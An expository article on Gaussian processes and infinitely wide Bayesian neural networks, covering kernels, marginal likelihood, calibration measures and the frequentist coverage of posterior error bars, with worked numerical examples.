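# Infinite-width and non-parametric models for flexible, well-calibrated learning

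## Non-parametric models, Gaussian processes and calibration

A non-parametric model is a statistical model whose effective number of parameters can grow with the data, without a fixed limit. The best-known example in machine learning is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Some neural networks turn into Gaussian processes as their layers become infinitely wide. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed non-parametric models as a way to fit almost any relationship between inputs and outputs while still giving reliable error bars.

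It is hard for a model to be both flexible and well calibrated. Suppose an engineer predicts the wear on a machine part from its temperature by fitting a straight line. If the true relationship is curved, the line stays wrong no matter how many measurements the engineer adds, and its error bars shrink around the wrong answer. A curve with many adjustable coefficients can bend, but it can also pass exactly through a few noisy measurements and swing wildly between them. *Bayesian non-parametrics and the probabilistic approach to modelling* (Ghahramani, 2013) gives an example in which the best-fitting seventh-order polynomial passes through all eight data points but shoots up or down in the gaps. The fitted curve alone doesn't show that predictions in the gaps are unreliable. A useful model would also provide a measure of how far to trust each prediction.

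### Parametric and non-parametric models

The number of parameters in a parametric model is finite and fixed in advance. A straight line, for example, has two, a slope and an intercept. Ghahramani describes the parameters as a bottleneck between past data and future predictions, because once they are known, predictions no longer depend on the data. The model's complexity is therefore bounded even if the amount of data is not. A non-parametric model removes this bottleneck. Despite the name, it has infinitely many parameters, usually in the form of an unknown function. No finite summary can replace the training data, so the model has to store more information about the data as the dataset grows.

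A model with infinitely many parameters can easily overfit, which means fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern, if the method picks the single best-fitting setting of the parameters. A Bayesian method instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of settings that predicted the data well and lowers the rest, which gives the posterior. To predict a new output, the method averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. In the eight-point example, many polynomials pass close to the data but disagree in the gaps, so the averaged prediction has wide error bars there.

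The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data under the model, averaged over the prior. This averaging penalizes complexity, an effect statisticians call an automatic Occam's razor. Probabilities sum to one, so a model that could have produced many datasets must assign each a small probability. On the eight points, polynomials of order zero to three had much higher marginal likelihoods than those of higher order.

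Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000), in *Occam's Razor*, showed why the marginal likelihood need not favour small models over infinite ones. They fitted sums of sines and cosines up to a highest frequency D, with a Gaussian prior on every coefficient, to 24 noisy observations of a step function, arranged in two clumps. When the prior gave all frequencies the same variance, the marginal likelihood peaked at about D = 6, and the model with that D confidently predicted a dip between the clumps that did not exist. When the prior variance instead fell with the cube of the frequency, the marginal likelihood levelled off once D was large enough, and adding further terms hardly changed the predictions or their error bars.

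The difference comes from the typical functions under each prior. With equal variances, each added frequency makes them more jagged, whereas under the cubic scaling the high frequencies contribute so little that the functions converge to smooth ones as D grows. The razor penalises the complexity of the functions that the prior favours, which the number of coefficients measures poorly. When Rasmussen and Ghahramani fixed D at 200 and varied the scaling exponent instead, the marginal likelihood peaked again, near an exponent of three.

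In an exchange that Andrew Gelman published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay gave the example of a function with infinitely many parameters and one setting that controls its wiggliness. A wigglier function would fit the data better, but inference yields a smoother one. Gelman, a statistician, accepted the example but objected to using Occam's razor as an excuse to delete terms from a model. He also raised a practical worry, that "bigger models need bigger prior distributions".

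Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term "soft inductive bias" for the general approach of allowing every solution but preferring simple ones. In one of his examples, a Gaussian process fits a set of labelled photographs with no training error even after experimenters alter some of the labels. Its accuracy on new images declines steadily as they alter more labels, but remains reasonable. So a model that can memorise noise can still learn the pattern. This approach still depends on the prior. If the prior treats the true function or noise as implausible, which statisticians call misspecification, averaging over the prior offers no protection.

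### Neural networks, ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network passes its input through successive layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps that reduce the error on the training data. A layer's width is the number of units in it, and the network's depth is the number of layers. Width connects neural networks to non-parametric models because a wider layer has more weights, and the modeller can in principle let the width go to infinity.

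Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, so it gives no posterior to average over. A deep ensemble is a substitute that needs relatively little computation. The user trains several networks independently, usually from different random starting weights, and averages their predictions. Where the networks disagree, the user has reason to doubt the answer.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble captures only part of what a user may want to know. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a forum survey of the field, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A dozen networks trained to bet on the outcome will all bet on heads, although the next toss is close to unpredictable. Their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data or a better model could remove, and here there is almost none. The rest is noise in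 the outcome itself, called aleatoric uncertainty. To cover both, each network has to output a probability instead of a bet. The average of those probabilities is then near 51%.

### Gaussian process regression

For a Gaussian process (GP), the average over infinitely many functions has an exact formula. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a GP in its chapter *Regression* as a set of random variables, possibly infinite, in which every finite selection is jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the values of an unknown function f at different inputs. For any five inputs, for example, the GP gives a five-dimensional Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those inputs.

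A mean function and a kernel determine that distribution. Modellers often set the mean function to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and so determines which inputs count as similar. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. It equals 1 at distance zero and falls to about 0.01 at distance 3. Functions drawn from this prior are smooth and change appreciably over a distance of about one unit, their length-scale. The same prior arises from a linear regression with infinitely many basis functions, which is why the model is non-parametric.

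Suppose there are n training inputs, and that each observed output is the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write y for the list of observed outputs, K for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I for the identity matrix, and c(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and the n training inputs. With a zero mean function, the posterior distribution of f(x) is Gaussian, with

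mean m(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance v(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The factor c(x) gives more weight to observations at inputs similar to x. The inverse matrix discounts observations for noise and redundancy, since two measurements at nearly the same input carry less than twice the information of one. The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the observations reduce it. The variance v(x) measures epistemic uncertainty about the function, and the variance of a new noisy measurement is v(x) + σ². Inverting the matrix takes time that grows with the cube of n, which makes it slow for large datasets.

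One observation is enough to see the formulas at work. Let the observed output be y = 1, the kernel exp(−d²/2) and the noise variance 0.1. The matrix K + σ²I is then the single number 1.1. At distance 0.5 from the observation the kernel value is 0.88, so the mean is 0.88/1.1 = 0.80 and the variance is 1 − 0.88²/1.1 = 0.29. Other distances go the same way:

| Distance from the observation | Kernel value | Predictive mean of f | Predictive variance of f |
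|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Even at the observation itself, the mean is 0.91 rather than 1 because part of the measured value may be noise. Three units away, the observation has almost no influence, so the prediction is close to the prior, with mean near 0 and variance almost 1. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives roughly −0.26 to 1.86 at distance 0.5 and −1.95 to 1.97 at distance 3.

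The observed outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so for fixed kernel settings the error bars depend on where the data lie and not on the values observed there. If the measurement had been 5, the mean at distance 0.5 would be 4.0 and the variance would still be 0.29. But an output of 5 is nearly five standard deviations from zero under this prior, which is strong evidence that the kernel or the noise setting is wrong.

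The observed values do affect the error bars indirectly, when the modeller uses them to choose the settings. The usual method is to maximise the logarithm of the marginal likelihood,

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

where the vertical bars denote the determinant. The first term rewards fit, the second penalises priors that spread over many possible datasets, and the third is a constant. In the one-point example the total is −1.4 when y = 1 and −12.3 when y = 5, so the surprise that the variance formula ignores does show up here.

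An experiment in *Regression* shows how much the settings matter. The data came from a GP with length-scale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When the length-scale was fixed at 0.3 and the other settings were chosen by marginal likelihood, the estimated noise dropped to 0.00005. The model then fitted every small bump as signal, and its error bars widened rapidly away from the data. When the length-scale was fixed at 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89, and the model fitted a slowly varying curve and attributed much of the variation to noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the settings that had generated the data, though in this case there were true settings to find.

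### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write this condition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the true class and P̂ is the confidence in that prediction. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

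If the function and the noise came from the distributions that a GP assumes, the GP's 95% intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time, averaged over draws from those distributions. Real data may not match these assumptions, and the intervals can then be badly miscalibrated, so researchers check calibration on data that the model has not seen.

For classifiers the common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the share of predictions in it:

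ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have confidence near 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while the other 40 have confidence near 0.6 and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within a bin.

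Two other measures need no bins. For an event that either happens (1) or does not (0), the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. As Guo and colleagues note, the NLL is lowest in expectation exactly when the model gives the true probabilities. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since −log p is 0.69 when the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave 0.01.

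When the output is a number, the most direct check is coverage, the frequency with which a stated interval contains the true value. If 95% intervals contain it only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident. The NLL applies here too. For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and variance s², an outcome y costs

½ log(2πs²) + (y − m)²/(2s²)

An s² that is too small makes the second term very large when the prediction is wrong, and one that is too large increases the first term. *Regression* uses this log loss to compare models of a robot arm that predict the torque at one joint from 21 measurements of the arm's position and motion. A GP approximation had a squared error of 0.011, as a fraction of the variance in the test outputs, compared with 0.075 for linear regression. Its log loss was also lower, at −2.25 compared with −1.29, on a scale where a model that ignores the inputs scores about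 zero. A physics-based model of the arm had no log loss because its predictions had no error bars.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. The second forecaster also has an ECE of zero, but a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.21 for the first.

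The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters because it measures more than calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) breaks the expected score into calibration error plus the uncertainty inherent in the outcomes, minus a term called refinement, or sharpness, which rewards predictions that correctly depart from the base rate. In the rainy town, both forecasters have zero calibration error and the inherent uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second forecaster's refinement is 0.12, and the first's is zero. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes calibration as relative to an information level, and the constant forecaster uses none of the available information.

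Two numerical forecasts can also both be calibrated when one is less precise than the other. In an example from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, each day's mean comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome comes from a Gaussian around that mean, also with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the day's mean gives 95% intervals 3.9 units long. One who knows only the long-run distribution gives the same Gaussian every day, with mean 0 and variance 2, and intervals 5.5 units long. Both achieve 95% coverage. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore set the goal of making predictive distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

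A GP can be calibrated but uninformative, like the climate forecaster. If the length-scale in the one-point example is reduced from 1 to 0.1, the kernel value at distance 0.5 is practically zero, so the prediction there is just the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the function's values do have that spread overall, the intervals will have correct coverage, even though the model has learned almost nothing from its data.

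## The 1990s argument for networks with infinitely many units

In the early 1990s, a researcher training a neural network had to decide how many hidden units to put between the inputs and the output. A network with too many units for the amount of data would overfit. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), the physicist David MacKay used the marginal likelihood to compare networks with different architectures and to set the penalty on large weights.

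Radford Neal, then at the University of Toronto, argued in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1994), that a Bayesian has no reason to use a smaller network when data are scarce. The prior should reflect the problem, and collecting 50 measurements instead of 5,000 does not make the true relationship simpler. For most real problems, there is no reason to believe that a small network could represent that relationship exactly. Neal therefore let the number of hidden units go to infinity instead of searching for the right number, and looked for priors on the weights that would still produce reasonable functions. Neal (1996) published a revised version of the thesis as a book under the same title.

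MacKay came to share this view. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *David MacKay Symposium* (2016) that MacKay told him to stop looking for the right number of hidden units, because it should be infinite and "you should use them all". When Lawrence pointed out that MacKay had written in one of his papers that finding this number was a main outstanding challenge, MacKay replied that he no longer thought so.

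The argument applies only to methods that average over weights. Christopher Williams noted in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996) that an infinite network makes no sense when fitting a single setting of the weights.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

A network with one hidden layer of H units computes

f(x) = b + v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H h_H(x)

where h_j(x) is the output of hidden unit j, v_j is the weight on that output, and b is a constant called the bias. All the hidden units share the same nonlinear function, called the activation function. The prior makes all the weights random and independent. Every hidden unit has the same distribution of incoming weights. The output weights v_j share a distribution with mean zero and variance ω²/H, and b is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_b².

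Since the output weights and the bias average to zero, so does f(x) at every input. To find the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, multiply out f(x)f(x′) and average over the prior. Products that involve two different output weights average to zero, because the weights are independent. That leaves the bias term and H identical terms, each equal to (ω²/H) E[h(x)h(x′)], where E denotes the average over a unit's incoming weights. The H cancels:

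k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x)h(x′)]

This cancellation is the reason for dividing the variance by H. If the variance of each weight stayed the same as H grew, the spread of the output would grow without limit.

The remaining step is to show that the outputs become Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a suitably scaled sum of many independent contributions from the same distribution approaches a Gaussian if their variance is finite. The output at one input is such a sum, with one contribution from each hidden unit. A Gaussian process also requires the outputs at any finite set of inputs to be jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted combination of them, such as 2f(x₁) − f(x₂) + f(x₃), must be Gaussian. Each combination is also a sum of independent contributions from the hidden units, so it too approaches a Gaussian. The random network therefore converges to a GP with kernel k.

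The derivation requires only the bias to be Gaussian, not the other weights. Williams assumed an activation function with bounded output, which excludes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which is common in modern networks. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, proved a more general version for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem requires independent, zero-mean weights with finite variances and a finite average of h(x)². The ReLU meets this condition under Gaussian weights because its output grows only linearly. Other researchers have extended the limit to deep networks.

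### Williams's kernel

Neal's theorem established that the limiting GP exists, but a modeller also needs a formula for E[h(x)h(x′)]. Williams found one for an S-shaped activation function, the error function (erf), which rises from −1 to 1 and closely resembles the tanh function that many networks used. Write x̃ for the input with a 1 placed in front of it, to account for the hidden unit's own bias, and let the incoming weights be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Then

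E[h(x)h(x′)] = (2/π) arcsin [ 2x̃ᵀΣx̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃′ᵀΣx̃′)) ]

With this kernel, the GP regression formulas give the exact predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network. The alternative at the time was Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a finite network's posterior by a random walk through its weights. Williams worried about how long the walk would take to converge. He remarked that, somewhat paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

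The squared exponential kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, whereas the arcsine kernel also depends on where they lie relative to the origin. For example, with a single input variable, variances of 1 for the incoming weight and hidden bias, and no output bias, the outputs at x = 1 and x = −1 are uncorrelated. At 3 and −3 their correlation is −0.69, and at 10 and −10 it is −0.92. Far from the origin, most hidden units are close to 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so the two outputs tend to have opposite signs. With several input variables and inputs far from the origin, E[h(x)h(x′)] is approximately 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

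These differences affect the error bars. Suppose a modeller makes one noiseless observation at x = 3 and wants a prediction at x = 20. With ω² = 1, the formulas give:

| Kernel | Prior standard deviation at x = 20 | Standard deviation there after the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length-scale 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infinite network, erf units | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Infinite network, ReLU units | 14.2 | 3.7 |

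Under the squared exponential, an observation at x = 3 is too far away to affect the prediction at x = 20. Functions made of erf units flatten out far from the origin, so the value at 3 is good evidence about the value at 20. Functions made of ReLU units keep rising or falling, and the error bars widen with distance. All three predictions follow correctly from their priors, and a modeller with data only near x = 3 cannot tell from the data which one to trust at 20.

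Williams also derived the kernel for units shaped like Gaussian bumps, with centres scattered at random around the origin. It is a squared exponential multiplied by factors that shrink with distance from the origin, because fewer bumps lie farther out. As the centres spread wider, the kernel approaches an ordinary squared exponential. In that limit, however, the output weights need infinite variance to keep the function from vanishing, so the central limit theorem no longer applies.

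Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves combined the kernels of four activation functions using adjustable weights that sum to one. A finite dataset may not contain enough information to tell different mixtures apart.

Williams expected the gap between the prior of a network with H hidden units and the limiting GP to shrink like 1/√H. To see how many units a network needs in practice to match the GP, he drew datasets with one input variable from the GP and compared the GP's predictions with those of finite networks, which he ran with Neal's Monte Carlo software. The networks typically needed hundreds of hidden units to perform similarly, although 10 were enough for some datasets.

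### Why an infinite network can pass Occam's razor

A network with infinitely many weights need not lose a comparison that penalises complexity. MacKay (1992) separated two levels of inference, first fitting each model to the data and then comparing the models. The second level uses the marginal likelihood, which is roughly the likelihood of the best fit multiplied by an "Occam factor" for each parameter. This factor is the range of values that remains plausible after seeing the data, divided by the range that the prior allowed.

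Suppose the prior allows a weight to lie anywhere in a range of width 10, and the data narrow this to 0.1. The Occam factor is 1/100, so including the weight raises the marginal likelihood only if the fitted weight makes the data more than a hundred times as probable. If the data do not constrain a weight, its range does not narrow, so the factor is 1 and there is no penalty. In Neal's construction, each output weight has less effect on the output as the network widens, so the data constrain it less. The millionth hidden unit adds another weight but hardly changes the marginal likelihood. Rasmussen and Ghahramani's sines and cosines behaved the same way once the prior variance fell fast enough with frequency.

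The penalty instead falls on the few settings that determine how variable the functions are, such as the variance of the incoming weights. Suppose two nearby inputs both have an observed output of 1, and two priors each give the outputs a variance of 1. A smooth prior gives the two outputs a correlation of 0.9, and a very flexible one makes them independent. The probability density of the observed pair is 0.216 under the smooth prior and 0.059 under the flexible one. If the outputs had been 1 and −1, the density would still have been 0.059 under the flexible prior, but about 0.00002 under the smooth one. In this example, flexibility lowers the density by a factor of almost four when the smooth prior fits the data, and raises it by a factor of several thousand when it does not.

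The activation function and the prior on incoming weights also determine how rough the functions are. If each hidden unit jumps from −1 to 1 at a random point, the function's values at two nearby inputs differ only because of the units that jump between them. The number of these units is proportional to the distance between the inputs, which makes the function jagged and locally similar to Brownian motion, the path of a particle undergoing random collisions. Units that change gradually give smooth functions. Neal showed that suitable priors can also produce intermediate degrees of roughness.

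A 2018 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem of overfitting*, points out that this protection against overfitting holds only on average over the prior. The protection can also fail when the modeller chooses many kernel settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, because this fits those settings instead of averaging over them. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) identified cases in which models with a neural network inside the kernel overfit in this way.

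Williams's calculation required such settings to be fixed. If the variance of the output weights is unknown, averaging over it makes the weights dependent on one another, because one large weight makes it more likely that the others are large too. The central limit theorem then no longer applies in its usual form, and the limit is not Gaussian. He suggested solving the GP for each value of the settings and then averaging the predictions by Monte Carlo, which has far fewer dimensions to explore once the weights have been integrated out.

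### The broader case for non-parametric models

Two decades later, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Ghahramani, 2015) restated the argument for a general scientific audience. Ghahramani observed that highly flexible systems often predict best, especially when they learn from large datasets. He wrote that a model can get this flexibility from a very large number of parameters, as in a translation network of the time with 384 million, or from non-parametric components. With very large datasets, he considered an overly simple model a greater danger than overfitting.

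Ghahramani acknowledged that deep networks were succeeding at speech and image recognition without explicitly representing uncertainty about their weights. His argument was about problems where a decision depends on the uncertainty. He also cited a GP method for face recognition that outperformed both humans and the deep learning methods of the day, but deep networks have since become the standard approach for it.

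The same reasoning applies to clustering, where the number of clusters is awkward to choose. A Dirichlet process mixture allows infinitely many. In one description, each new data point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. With that constant set to 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 7 for 1,000 points and 14 for a million. Ghahramani's example was a social network in which the number of inferred communities grows with the number of people. The tutorial *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning* (Neal, 2004) covered infinite mixtures alongside neural networks and GPs.

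### MacKay's objection

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), Neal's discovery prompted a move among machine learning researchers from neural networks to GPs. MacKay questioned this move in 1998, asking, "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?" (quoted in *Deep Kernel Learning*, 2015).

Neural networks had been appealing partly because they discover features. A network trained to read handwritten digits might develop one hidden unit that responds to closed loops and another that responds to vertical strokes. Two images of an 8 would then count as similar because both contain two loops, even if few of their pixels match. *Deep Kernel Learning* contrasts the finitely many, highly adaptive basis functions of neural networks with the infinitely many fixed ones of GPs. In Williams's kernel, E[h(x)h(x′)] is an average over the prior, so the modeller can compute it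 before seeing any labels. The labels then change the predictions but not which images count as similar, except through a handful of settings such as the weight variances. With the usual kernels, GPs served mostly as smoothing devices.

MacKay granted that smoothing is enough for many practical problems. His objection was about the other problems, and researchers later proved that on some of these a fixed kernel needs far more data than a network that learns features.

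The loss also occurs in a network with two outputs, say a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, that share the same hidden units. In a finite network, the outputs are uncorrelated under the prior but still dependent, since strongly active hidden units tend to make both large in magnitude. With ω² = 1 and no biases, the covariance between the squares of the two outputs at the same input is the variance of h(x)² divided by H, which falls to zero as the network widens. In the limit the outputs are independent GPs, so if the noise is also independent, measurements of blood pressure do not change the model's predictions of heart rate. Training a finite network on both tasks can help because the tasks share features, but the infinite network loses this advantage.

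### Heavy-tailed weights

Neal had already explained why the hidden units do not represent hidden features. In a passage that *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) quotes, he wrote that "with Gaussian priors the contributions of individual hidden units are all negligible". In a network with 10,000 hidden units and ω² = 1, for example, a typical output weight is about 0.01 and the largest is about 0.04, so the function depends only on the units' average behaviour.

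To fix this, he kept the infinite network but changed the prior. The central limit theorem needs contributions with finite variance. If the output weights come from a distribution with tails heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the sum can instead converge to a non-Gaussian stable distribution. A distribution is stable if adding independent copies gives the same shape, up to scale and shift. An index α between 0 and 2 sets how heavy the tails are, with α = 2 for the Gaussian. For α below 2, the probability of a value larger than t falls in proportion to t^(−α), and the weights must shrink like H^(−1/α) rather than H^(−1/2).

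The Cauchy distribution, which has α = 1, shows the effect. Dividing each of H standard Cauchy weights by H and adding them up gives another standard Cauchy variable, whose absolute value exceeds 1 half the time. For large H, the probability that at least one scaled weight exceeds 1 in absolute value stays near 47%. With Gaussian weights in a network of 10,000 units, that probability is practically zero. Under the Cauchy prior, a few hidden units can therefore matter a great deal even in an infinitely wide network, and the data can determine what those units respond to. Neal thought that networks with several hidden layers would be most interesting with a combination of Gaussian and heavy-tailed priors.

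Stable processes are harder to compute with because they have no counterpart to the simple GP formulas for the posterior mean and variance. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by writing the heavy-tailed model as a Gaussian one with random scales. A symmetric stable weight has the same distribution as a Gaussian weight whose variance is itself a heavy-tailed random number. Once those variances and the hidden units' incoming weights are fixed, the function is a GP and the usual formulas apply. Its kernel is a sum over hidden units, each weighted by its own random variance. This sum would converge to a fixed average as the network widens if the weights were ordinary Gaussians, but with heavy tails a few terms dominate it, so the kernel remains random and the data can make some kernels more probable than others.

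*Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* uses a related construction for networks with several layers. Each hidden unit has a random variance that all its outgoing weights share. If the distribution of these variances allows occasional large values, the limit is a mixture of GPs in which some units keep a non-negligible influence. The shared variances also keep the outputs dependent, a property lost in the Gaussian limit.

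Predicting with these models requires averaging over many possible kernels, usually by simulation, whereas an ordinary GP with fixed settings needs a single matrix calculation. This helps explain why most work on infinite networks kept to the Gaussian limit. In the lecture slides *Gaussian Processes*, Rasmussen (2023) still described GPs as the only practical class of probability distributions over functions.

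## When the error bars of an infinite model are correct

Bayes' rule gives the error bars of a Gaussian process an exact guarantee, but the guarantee is an average over the prior. Suppose the true function f is a random draw from the prior, and the data y come from f with exactly the noise that the model assumes. Let C(y) be an interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability for f(x). Then

P(f(x) ∈ C(y) | y) = 0.95 for every dataset y, by construction, so

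P(f(x) ∈ C(y)) = E[P(f(x) ∈ C(y) | y)] = 0.95

The proof works for any kernel, any amount of data and any number of parameters, including infinitely many. However, a user usually faces one fixed function and wants to know how often the interval would contain the truth if someone repeated the measurements on it. This frequency, called the frequentist coverage, can be far from 95%.

### One fixed truth

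Take a single unknown number with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 0.25, and one measurement with noise variance 1. The posterior mean is 0.2 times the measurement and the posterior variance is 0.2, so the 95% interval extends 0.88 either side of its centre. If the true value is 2, the centre averages 0.4. The interval then reaches 2 only when the measurement exceeds 5.6, which takes an error of more than 3.6 standard deviations. The same calculation for other true values gives:

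| True value | Distance from zero in prior standard deviations | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.015% |

The average of these figures over the prior is exactly 95%, because the prior makes large values rare, but that average doesn't help someone whose true value is 2.

When only one number is unknown, more data solve the problem. Coverage at a true value of 2 is 88% after 100 measurements and 94% after 1,000. The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Fischer, 2025) summarises it, the posterior given a large sample is approximately normal whatever the prior. In smooth models with finitely many parameters, 95% Bayesian intervals therefore end up with about 95% coverage.

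### Infinitely many unknowns

When a model has infinitely many parameters, its posterior may not even converge to the truth as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) review the known results in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*. For a die with finitely many faces, the posterior converges to the true probabilities as long as the prior does not rule them out. For a die with infinitely many faces, Freedman constructed a prior in 1963 that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet whose posterior converges with probability one to a different distribution. Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that the posterior does converge to the truth for almost every truth drawn from the prior, but this guarantee is again limited to the prior's own draws.

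Gaussian priors for regression avoid this particular failure. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, wrote the unknown function as a sum of fixed waves with infinitely many unknown coefficients θ₁, θ₂, .... The data give a noisy reading of each coefficient with noise variance 1/n, where n corresponds to the sample size. In his main example, the prior gives the i-th coefficient variance 1/i². The posterior mean then converges to the truth for every function whose squared coefficients have a finite sum.

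The error bars behave worse. At n = 10,000, the prior variance of coefficient 200 is a quarter of its noise variance, the same ratio as in the example with one unknown number. At n = 1,000,000, coefficient 2,000 has that ratio. More data push the problem to higher frequencies, but the prior always outweighs the data for some coefficients. In an infinite model, the bias from the prior stays about the same size as the noise, whereas in a finite model it eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

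Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that regions meant to contain the whole function can have very low coverage. For almost every function drawn from the prior, the coverage falls below any positive number, however small, at infinitely many sample sizes. Coverage averaged over the prior can still be 95%, because it is low for different functions at different sample sizes.

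Freedman's formulas show how the failure arises. In the Bayesian view, the squared distance between the function and its posterior mean is random and has some variance. Once the function is fixed, part of that variance becomes a constant offset, which Freedman called Bayes bias. With prior variances of 1/i², the offset accounts for one eighth of the variance. If the offset is one of its own standard deviations from zero, a 95% region covers the function about 92% of the time when the offset is unfavourable and about 98% when it is favourable. As n grows, the offset fluctuates and eventually exceeds any bound.

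It wanders very slowly, though. In the 1986 report version of the paper, Cox showed that its largest excursions grow like the square root of log log n, which is only 2.3 when n is 10^100. The collapse matters little in practice for functions that resemble draws from the prior. Functions rougher than those draws are a much more serious problem.

### A prior smoother than the truth

A posterior's contraction rate is how fast it gathers around the truth. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, derived this rate from two properties of a GP: how closely functions in the space generated by its kernel can approximate the truth, and how much prior probability lies close to zero. Castillo (2008), in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, proved matching lower bounds, so the rates are exact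 in various settings.

The result is simplest in terms of smoothness, which roughly counts how many derivatives a function has. A truth of smoothness β has coefficients for which the sum of i^(2β)θᵢ² is finite. A prior of smoothness α gives the i-th coefficient variance i^(−1−2α), so Freedman's example has α = 0.5. Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, showed that the error then shrinks like

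n^(−min(α, β)/(1 + 2α))

The best rate any method can guarantee is n^(−β/(1 + 2β)), which this prior reaches only when α = β. These rates account only for smoothness, and GPs can do worse than deep networks on functions built by composing simpler ones.

Knapik and colleagues also worked out the coverage. If the prior is rougher than the truth (α < β), the coverage of a 95% region for the whole function tends to 100%. If the prior is smoother (α > β), there are truths for which it tends to zero. If the two match, the answer depends on the function. The formulas make it possible to calculate an example. Let the true coefficients be i^(−3/2), which corresponds to β = 1 up to a borderline technicality, and let n be ten million:

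| Prior smoothness α | Typical error of the posterior mean | Radius of the 95% region | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.023 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.0054 | 0.0066 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0054 | 96% |
| 1.1 | 0.0054 | 0.0046 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.0013 | almost 0% |

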